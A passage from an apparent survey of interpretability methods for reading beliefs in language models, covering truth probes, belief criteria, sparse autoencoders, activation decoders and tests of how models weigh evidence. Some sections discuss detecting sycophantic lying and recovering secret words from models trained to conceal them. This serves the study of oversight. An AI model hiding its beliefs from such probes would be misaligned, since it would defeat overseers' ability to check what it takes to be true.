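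Each question gets two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and the model processes both. The obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear function then turns each activation into a probability, $p(x_i^+)$ for the "Yes" version of question $i$ and $p(x_i^-)$ for the "No" version. Training adjusts that function to make the following loss as small as possible over $n$ questions:

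$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

The squared bracket penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe could avoid that penalty by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the other term adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version about cats and 0.2 to the "No" version. The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2², or 0.05. Assigning 0.5 to both would give a loss of 0.25, and assigning 1 and 0 would give a loss of zero.

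The loss never mentions truth, so it can't determine which end of the scale is "true". A perfect probe with all its answers reversed has the same loss of zero. Burns and colleagues scored their probes under both readings and kept the higher accuracy, and they suggest that conjunctions could settle the matter without labels. ("A and B" is true less often than "A", so conjunctions should lean towards the false end.)

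On ten datasets, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tested whether the method stays accurate when a model's outputs become less accurate. When they put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search stayed about the same (82.1% before and 83.8% after). This is the most interesting result for the problem of models that output falsehoods, but it comes from a single model, because the wrong answers misled few of the others.

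### Other properties with the same structure

But properties other than truth also have this structure. For any yes-or-no property of a question, a probe has exactly zero loss if it outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probe tracks truth if the property is "the correct answer is yes", but it has the same loss if the property is "most people in Western countries would answer yes", in which case it tracks common opinion.

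A probe can read such a property only if the activations contain it, which rules out most arbitrary choices. It doesn't rule out common opinion, since representing what people would say would help a model predict human writing. Herrmann and Levinstein list common opinion among the rivals to truth, along with truth in some other possible world. "True and easy to verify" is another rival on the usual test questions, because someone can look up the answer to each of them.

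Later papers raise doubts about how much the logical constraint contributes even when the method works. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that much of the method's success comes from the paired inputs and ordinary unsupervised learning, and that the consistency term may not matter much. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the method assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, but in some datasets it may be something else. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search and found that, like the supervised probes, it failed to generalise in very basic ways.

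### Why a probe can reverse on negated sentences

Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded to these failures in *The Geometry of Truth* by assembling cleaner sets of simple true and false statements and studying how the activations are arranged. They found linear structure, but the direction separating true from false seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. One of their explanations was that a model represents truth linearly for several kinds of statement but has no single feature for all of them.

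An invented example shows how that could produce the negation failure. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 3 if the city and country belong together and −3 if they don't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A simple way to get a direction, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones. A statement's score is how far its activation lies along that direction.

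| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on affirmative statements | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Egypt (false) | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Egypt (true) | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

Training the probe on affirmative statements alone gives the direction (2, 6), which depends mostly on whether the city and country belong together. It classifies those statements perfectly and gets every negated one wrong. Training on all four gives (2, 0), which classifies them all correctly. The activations contained a signal for truth in both cases, but in affirmative statements it matches the stronger signal for whether the city and country belong together, so training on those alone doesn't favor it.

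Something close to this happens in real models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements of fact at each layer of a model and tested them on negated versions. The score was the chance that a probe rates a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 0 means a perfect reversal. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, they scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and began to work in the middle layers. An assessor who chose a layer by its score on affirmative statements could have picked one of the early layers without knowing that its probe reversed true and false on negated statements.

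Bürger and colleagues (2024) also found that middle layers did best. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after some preprocessing, their classifier identified true and false statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. The test statements were unambiguous, so the figure doesn't apply to harder questions. Depth can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read layers 52, 56 and 60 of the 60-layer LLaMA 30b, where the reversal should already have ended if that model behaved the same way.

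### How far truth directions generalise

New statements can differ from the training examples in ways other than negation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes across five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Linear probes trained on one type mostly worked on the others. They failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. The angle between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the activations are spread out, predicted almost perfectly how well one probe would do on the other's data ($R^2$ = 0.98).

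A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, including the two kinds of lying. That alone doesn't establish that the types share a common mark, because a probe can combine separate marks. Suppose the first number in an activation records the truth of statements about cities and is 0 for everything else, and the second does the same for statements about arithmetic. A probe that adds the two numbers would then classify both kinds correctly, although the model marks them separately. Assessors can help distinguish the cases by erasure, which here means deleting from the activations whatever a probe for cities can read. If the truth of statements about arithmetic is still readable, the two marks are at least partly separate. Using such methods, the paper found some directions that apply to every type, some that apply to only one, and some that apply to several but not all.

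The paper also found that training a model to be a chat assistant moves sycophantic lying further from the other types of lying. A probe trained on plain falsehoods is therefore likely to miss sycophantic lies, the kind a chat assistant has most reason to tell, unless its training data also include examples of flattery.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

So a probe can score highly without detecting belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general way to decide such cases, which is to list what a belief does and check whether a candidate state inside the network does the same things. For this list, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can satisfy each to some degree, and the more it satisfies them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like.

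Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly right on statements that the model ought to get right. The assessor counts correct answers if the model has plain beliefs, or uses a proper scoring rule if it has credences. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding claims that nobody could have a firm opinion about, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, where a confident answer would be a bad sign. The probes that failed on negation meet the accuracy standard on their original data. Testing on more statements doesn't fully solve the problem, because every statement must have a known answer, and among such statements the true ones are also the ones scientists accept.

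An assessor can check whether a probe's values are coherent without knowing which sentences are true. The values should obey the rules of probability and stay the same when a sentence is reworded, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". They should also extend to combinations of sentences. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", it should give 0.1 to "Paris is not in France" and between 0.7 and 0.8 to the first two sentences joined by "and". If it gives the negated sentence 0.3 instead, the error is 0.2, and the assessor can average such errors over many sentences. But a representation of what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could also pass these checks. It would give a high value to "Holmes lives in Baker Street" and a low value to the negation, and a model can have such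 a representation without taking Holmes to be real.

Uniformity means that the same method of decoding works for every subject. A model would fail this standard if it stored truth along one line but put "true" at opposite ends for cities and for numbers. An assessor can check for uniformity by training a probe on some subjects and testing it on others, as Azaria and Mitchell did, or by comparing the directions of separately trained probes. Uniformity alone doesn't pick out truth, because a direction that separates past from present tense could work equally well in sentences about cities, numbers and animals. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt the standard for practical reasons, because without it nobody could read a model's beliefs on a new subject. They would still count a more complicated arrangement as uniform if someone could predict it. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that probes for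 more complex combinations of sentences work better at later layers, and a reliable rule for choosing the layer would be enough to meet the standard.

Use requires the model to rely on the representation when determining its output, as one relies on a belief. Assessors can test this by intervening on the representation, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true or false, shifted the activations from "true" towards "false", and measured the change in the probabilities of the two answers. Passing such a test is not enough for belief either. If an assessor changes a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is", so the model uses that representation, but the representation isn't a judgement that anything is the case.

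Use is also the hardest standard to test, because the effect of a belief depends on what the system is trying to do. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two will produce different text. Also, if the model only has to answer "True" or "False", a direction that merely made the word "True" more likely would pass the test. A better test is to ask the model about something that follows from the claim. If the edit has changed what the model takes to be true about Paris, it should also change the model's answer when asked which currency a visitor needs there.

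### Accuracy instead of reasonableness

The first of these standards, accuracy, looks philosophically odd because people can have false beliefs for good reasons, and so could a model. If its developers trained it on documents that consistently place Paris in Egypt, it would be reasonable for the model to believe that Paris is in Egypt. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a standard of reasonableness would be more appealing in principle, but they choose accuracy because it is much easier to test. Nobody can say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They also want beliefs to explain why models succeed at their tasks, and success comes from having true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones. They allow that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on specially selected or artificial text.

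The philosophy of interpretation offers a precedent. Donald Davidson argued that to make sense of a speaker of an unknown language, we have to begin by assuming that most of what the speaker believes is true. The assumption applies to obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and not to difficult ones, such as monetary policy. David Lewis's version is closer to assuming that the speaker is reasonable, so we should also attribute to the speaker the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training.

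Accuracy can be a misleading standard for a probe when the model is wrong. Suppose a model believes 950 of 1,000 test statements correctly and has picked up common misconceptions about the other 50. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score 95%. Another probe that relied partly on some other sign of truth might score 97%, and an assessor who picked the higher score would choose the wrong probe. From accuracy alone, the assessor can't tell whether a probe has misread the model or correctly read a mistaken belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore start with true beliefs, and would look for systematic false beliefs only after establishing a method that works on true ones. The other standards can help in the meantime. If a probe marks a misconception as true and its negation as false, and the model also acts on the misconception, a false belief is a better explanation than a faulty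 probe.

Contested questions are harder to assess, though people would like to know a model's view on them. Nobody can put "string theory is the correct framework for quantum gravity" or "humans have free will" in a test set, because there is no agreed answer to score against. An assessor has to train the probe on settled statements and trust that it still measures the same thing on unsettled ones. But an unsettled statement can be true without experts agreeing on it. A low value for string theory could mean that the model rejects it or that the model represents physicists as divided, and the assessor can't tell which from the training data.

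### All four standards together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to language models, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. In large models, the probes were strongly sensitive to truth, which meets the accuracy standard. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour (use), and training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects (uniformity). Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads, and they conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some philosophical theories. One of these is minimal functionalism. Functionalist theories count a state as a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of.

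Moderate coherence doesn't refute this conclusion, since the standards come in degrees and people aren't perfectly coherent either. But the earlier probes failed the coherence standard, and an assessor needs coherence to treat a model as having one view of the world. If the value for a sentence is only a rough guide to the value for its negation, the assessor can't say with confidence what the model takes to be true. The probe may be at fault, because noise in its readings would make even perfectly coherent beliefs look incoherent. Comparing the readings with the model's bets and decisions on the same statements could help the assessor check this. If the bets and decisions are more coherent than the readings, the probe is the more likely source of the errors.

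The positive results should also be interpreted with caution. Directions trained on varied data may combine several separate marks, as in the example of cities and arithmetic, so the best evidence of uniformity is success on a subject left out of training. A large model can have more than a thousand attention heads, and the best score among so many will be partly luck, so the assessor needs to confirm it on new statements. A reliable change in behaviour is not enough to show use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, which requires the model to behave as it would if it had the altered belief. On balance, the study makes it more plausible that large models represent truth and act on the representation. It gives weaker support to the claim that these representations form a consistent set of beliefs.

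All four standards apply to a model at one moment. A model might tag "the key is in the drawer" as true and its negation as false, use the same direction as for every other subject, and send people to the drawer. If it then reads that Ben has moved the key to the shelf and the tag stays at "true", it has still met every standard on the statements it was tested on. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model's beliefs could change while developers adjust its weights or while it processes new information in a conversation, and that it may be reasonable to expect some order in the second kind of change. They leave open what that order should be, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality constrains how beliefs change over time, and partly because researchers had no developed methods for comparing a model's beliefs at two moments.

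## Translating activations into sentences

A truth probe can rate only the statements an assessor thinks to give it. To find a belief that nobody suspected, the assessor needs a method that translates activations into words. The translation can omit information that the vector carries or add information that it doesn't, and the assessor can't tell from a fluent sentence whether either has happened.

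### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an activation into a few parts, each taken from a large learned dictionary of directions called features. Its encoder gives every feature $i$ a strength $f_i$, which is zero for most features and never negative. Its decoder adds up the features' directions $d_i$, multiplied by those strengths, to rebuild the activation:

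$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

In a common version, training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the offset is zero and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild the activation exactly with strengths 3 and 4, and the third rebuilds it exactly on its own with strength 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single direction, so training favours the single direction.

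Training doesn't name the features, so a person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is strongest, proposes a label such as "Paris", and checks how well the label predicts the feature's strength on other texts. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), labelling is the slowest stage and makes the process less reliable, because a label that scores well may fail when the data change. For example, a feature that someone labelled "Paris" after reading travel articles might also respond to text about fashion shows in Milan.

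Even with perfect labels, a list of active features doesn't show how a sentence relates the labelled concepts, or whether the model accepts the claim, doubts it or is only processing someone else's wish. For example, "Paris", "capital" and "France" could all be active for "Paris is the capital of France", "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "I wish Paris weren't the capital of France". If the list also included a feature for "doubt" and the text made two claims, the list wouldn't show which one the doubt concerned.

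An assessor can test for the missing structure with pairs of sentences such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". If the same features are active at the same strengths for both, the dictionary doesn't capture who chased whom, though the original activation may still encode it.

### Decoders that answer questions

Another approach is to train a language model, the decoder, to take the activations of another model, the target, as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Pan and colleagues introduced this task, LatentQA, in 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their training data consist of activations, questions and answers. The target processes a text, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, that gives it some attribute. The decoder then learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the resulting activations.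 Because a commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers, the decoder learns what the instructions imply, which need not be what the target takes to be true.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples of a wider range. Besides the LatentQA questions, these included yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations. The decoder's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation $v$. After the decoder's second layer, the researchers add $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

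$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

They then tested the decoders on information that was in a target model's weights but not in its input. In one test, the targets were 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another, the target models had learned facts about fictional people, such as a favourite food, and received only the text "My name is" and a name. The decoders for three open models gave the right answer about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without decoder training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so some of the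 decoders' errors may come from the target models' unreliable knowledge.

An error rate of 79% on secret words would matter less if the decoder's output showed which answers were guesses. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train it to express uncertainty, and it often gives an answer even when it is uncertain. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate a decoder's confidence on the secret-word task. Asking the decoder to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal for any of the four decoders. Scoring each candidate word directly worked best when the candidates could be listed in advance. For free-text answers, the best measure was how often 20 sampled answers agreed, although a decoder could still give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

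### Where the decoder gets its answer

Suppose the target model reads "United States" and the decoder, asked for the currency, answers "dollar". The target may have represented the dollar, or the decoder may have recovered only the country's name from the activations and supplied the currency from its own training.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared a LatentQA decoder with two baselines, all based on Llama-3.1-8B. The first baseline received the original text and the question but no activations. For the second, a separate network reconstructed the text from the activations, and an ordinary copy of the model answered the question using that reconstruction. The table shows the share of correct answers.

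| Question | Decoder | Original text only | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The equal averages mean that a good score on these questions is no evidence that the decoder reads the target's knowledge, though they don't prove that it works by reconstructing the text. In a further experiment, the decoder contained knowledge that the target lacked, and it made up answers from that knowledge.

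The most informative control is therefore to change what the target has learned while keeping the text and the decoder the same. An assessor could train one copy of a model on documents in which the fictional Maria Silva loves pizza and another on documents in which she loves sushi, then give both copies only her name. If the decoder outputs "pizza" for the first and "sushi" for the second, the difference must come from the activations. If it outputs "pizza" for both, the answer probably comes from the name or from the decoder's own associations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a related check. It keeps a list of candidate phrases fixed, swaps in a different activation and tests whether the ranking changes.

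Later decoders are designed to reduce these errors. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in the LatentQA data and the token-prediction task, and proposes better conversations and activations from several layers. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first reconstructs the text, which a reader can inspect, and then has a separate model answer from it. Compared with the strongest alternative, this improved recovery of a text's gist by up to 17.1 percentage points and of its details by up to 9.3. But a perfect reconstruction of "Ben said the key was in the drawer" would only show what the target model had read, not whether it believed Ben.

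### Rebuilding the activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a target model together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small error:

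$$\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(\text{description}) \rVert^2$$

The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, so the descriptions lost at least a fifth of it.

A description can be false even when the error is low. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might produce a description that includes a king the text doesn't mention. If the reconstructor turns the king's name into a vector close to the one for the dynasty, the false detail still gets a good reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

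They also tested whether the target model uses the information in a description. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The edit worked about half the time, and the model wrote endings such as "a ferocious mouse". This supports the claim that the model had planned the rhyme, but it doesn't support every other statement in the description.

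The descriptions can also pass the text-only control. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to infer attributes such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of four to eight activations than with the text. The activations must have carried the relevant clues, but the verbalizer, which had extra training, may have inferred the attribute from them itself. An assessor could check this with the pizza-and-sushi control, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these autoencoders lose little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned copies of the original model.

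### Words that a model is ready to produce

Another method avoids a trained decoder, and so avoids its inventions, but its output is only a list of words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the directions in an activation that make a model more likely to produce a given word, now or later. They measured how a tiny change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final residual stream at the same token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get one matrix, $J_\ell$, for each layer. The averaging separates a general readiness to produce a word from its use in one particular context. The readout is then

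$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

This is the model's usual last step, with $J_\ell$ replacing all the layers in between. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score and a direction. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the set of combinations of a few such directions, typically no more than 25.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the same kind of swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

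The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. For individual concepts, it accounted for 6% to 7%, but this part had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one test, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping only the J-space part of the concept put the replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

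But the model can use information without its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. An assessor who concluded from the J-space that the model took the passage to be French would predict its answers correctly but would wrongly expect it to continue in French. In another experiment, the model broke lines at about the right width, but a number appeared in the readout only when a question required it.

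Most words and names longer than one token have no direction of their own, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related, a limitation it shares with a list of sparse autoencoder features.

### A log of a system's attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is to build a thought logger. It would use facts about an AI system's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, to list as many of the system's propositional attitudes as possible over time. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability. A log for a household robot might contain "believes the cup is on the table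 (90%)" and "wants the cup to be in the sink". Ideally, the log would also give the system's reasons for each attitude and the internal mechanism responsible for it. Chalmers calls this a highly nontrivial research programme.

Existing methods can supply parts of such an entry. A probe can give a value for a statement the assessor has already written, and a lens or a sparse autoencoder can list concepts. A natural language autoencoder can produce whole sentences, but these may be false and may not distinguish a belief from an idea the model is only considering.

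One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases shows how hard it is to determine a model's attitude toward a claim. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it suspected the user of being a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. But the same data could have taught the model to switch languages on certain cues without forming any opinion about the user. To support the entry "believes the user is Russian", an assessor would need to find the same assumption affecting the model's other answers, such as its guess about where the user grew up.

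To capture beliefs that are in the weights but not in the current activations, a logger would have to draw them out with questions or find a way to read them from the weights.

### Content that no sentence matches exactly

Some of the information in a vector may have no exact translation. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries and used the blend in place of a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]". In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. It would be wrong to translate a vector 60% of the way towards France as "My sister wants to visit France", or as 60% confidence that she does. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activation was usually close to one country or the other, and a sentence naming that country became a reasonable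 translation.

Other content may stay continuous throughout. An internal map can place a key at an exact point on a shelf, which fixes its distance from everything else there. The sentence "The key is near the left end" leaves most of this out. A longer description with measurements would leave out less, but any finite description would still fit a range of positions. Similarity is even harder to put into sentences. A vector can place a shade of teal slightly closer to blue than to green, and at some distance from every other colour, and no short sentence states all those relations.

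One reply, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that an approximate attribution can still be correct enough to predict what a system does. Suppose a model has a credence of 65% in rain and the log entry reads "believes that rain is likely". If the model recommends an umbrella whenever its credence is above 50%, an assessor can predict the recommendation from the entry. But if it recommends cancelling a picnic only above 75%, the assessor can't predict that decision, because "likely" covers both 65% and 85%. An assessor can measure this loss by predicting the system's choices from the sentence and then from the activation, and comparing the errors. If the predictions from the sentence are as accurate for the choices under assessment, the sentence is detailed enough for those choices.

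## Following a belief under new evidence

A log entry such as "believes that heads is 50% likely" records what a system predicts, but not how much evidence it would take to change that prediction. To find out, an assessor has to give the system new evidence and measure how far its predictions move. A coin is a good first test because it is easy to calculate how far the predictions should move.

### How far one toss should move a forecast

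In the earlier coin example there were only two possible coins. Suppose instead that the coin's chance of heads, $\theta$, could be anything from 0 to 1, and that the observer considers every value equally likely. A particular sequence of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. By Bayes' rule, the observer's credence in each value of $\theta$ after the tosses is proportional to that number. The forecast for heads is the average of $\theta$ weighted by those credences:

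$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}$$

A standard result is that $\int_0^1 \theta^{i}(1-\theta)^{j}\,d\theta = \frac{i!\,j!}{(i+j+1)!}$. Applying it to both integrals gives

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{(k+1)!\,(n-k)!}{(n+2)!} \cdot \frac{(n+1)!}{k!\,(n-k)!} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose an observer forecasts the chance of heads as if one head and one tail had come up before the first toss. After one head in two tosses, the forecast is 2/4. After twenty heads in forty, it is 21/42. Both are 0.5, but if the next toss lands heads, the forecasts become 3/5, or 0.60, and 22/43, or about 0.51. An assessor who asked only for the current forecast couldn't tell an observer who had seen two tosses from one who had seen forty.

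### Content and weight

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. The two observers above have beliefs with the same content but different weights, 2 and 40.

To measure weight, the assessor gives a system old evidence in which a proportion $\pi$ of the tosses landed heads, then $m$ new tosses with a proportion $\kappa$ of heads. After repeating this with different proportions, the assessor fits a straight-line formula to the final forecasts:

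$$p = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

Here $a$ is the pull of the old evidence on the forecast, $S$ is the pull of the new evidence, and $c$ is a constant. The weight is

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

An ideal observer who saw $n$ old tosses and $m$ new ones has $a = n/(n+m+2)$ and $S = m/(n+m+2)$, so $w = n$. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a$ is 64/82, or 0.78, and $S$ is 16/82, or 0.195, so the weight is 64. If another system has $a = 0.40$ and $S = 0.32$, its weight is 16 × 0.40 / 0.32, or 20, so it treats the 64 old tosses as if there were 20. The table shows the forecasts of both, with an invented value of 0.14 for the second system's constant.

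| Old tosses | New tosses | Ideal observer | System with weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% heads | 75% heads | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 75% heads | 25% heads | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 25% heads | 75% heads | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 25% heads | 25% heads | 0.26 | 0.32 |

When the new tosses contradict the old ones, the second system ends up close to 50%, while the ideal observer still mostly follows the larger sample.

Weight is a ratio, so it doesn't change if a system squeezes all its forecasts towards 50%, which would shrink $a$ and $S$ by the same factor. A correct weight therefore isn't enough to show that a system responds well to evidence. A system with $a = 0.08$ and $S = 0.02$ also has a weight of 64, but it hardly responds to any evidence, old or new. An assessor judging predictive responsiveness should report both pulls along with the weight.

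### The same 64 tosses in different forms

Li, Wu and colleagues measured weights in nine open-weight chat models (models anyone can download), with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. They gave models a belief about a coin in six different ways.

| Route | What the model receives | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | the outcomes in order | the number of tosses |
| Summary | the numbers of heads and tails | the number of tosses stated |
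| Told rate | a source's report of the chance of heads | depends on trust in the source |
| Instruction | an order to assume a certain chance of heads | unlimited |
| Steering | a record, plus a vector that pushes the forecast | the same as for a record |
| Transplant | a short record, with activations copied from the end of a long one | that of the long record |

They also used two readouts, or ways of obtaining a prediction from the model. The continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next outcome in the text. The estimate is the model's answer to a question, usually how many of the next 100 tosses it expects to land heads. An ideal observer would give the same probability either way.

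In the smaller models, a record of tosses and a stated rate affected different outputs. When the proportion of heads in a record of 64 tosses rose by 10 points, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation rose by 7.4 points and its estimate by only 0.2. When the model was instead told the rate, its estimate moved by 9.9 points and its continuation by 0.1. Someone who showed this model 64 tosses and asked only for its estimate would therefore wrongly conclude that the tosses had almost no effect on it. In the larger models, records moved the estimate as well.

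The most direct test of weight needs no formula. Li, Wu and colleagues ran it on each of the six models they had on their own computers. They took records and summaries of 64 tosses after which the model gave almost the same estimate, and added the same 16 new tosses to both. An ideal observer's estimate would move equally far in both cases. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. The estimate moved equally far after both only in Qwen3-32B, and only when the question was about the next toss.

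Across the nine models, 64 tosses carried the weight of between 20 and 53 observations when presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 when presented as a summary. The table shows the weights for five of the models. One question asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, and the other asked for the chance that the next toss lands heads.

| Model | Record, 100 tosses | Summary, 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
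|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every figure should be 64. The errors go in both directions and don't shrink with size, so an assessor can't correct for them by multiplying by a constant. The average also combines different kinds of answers. After a summary and 16 new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the old proportion in 74% of its answers to the question about 100 tosses, and used the new tosses in various ways in the rest.

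The layout of the text also mattered. The 16 new tosses moved Llama-3.1-8B's continuation almost twice as much as they should have when they were on their own line, but had no effect when they continued the line of the old record.

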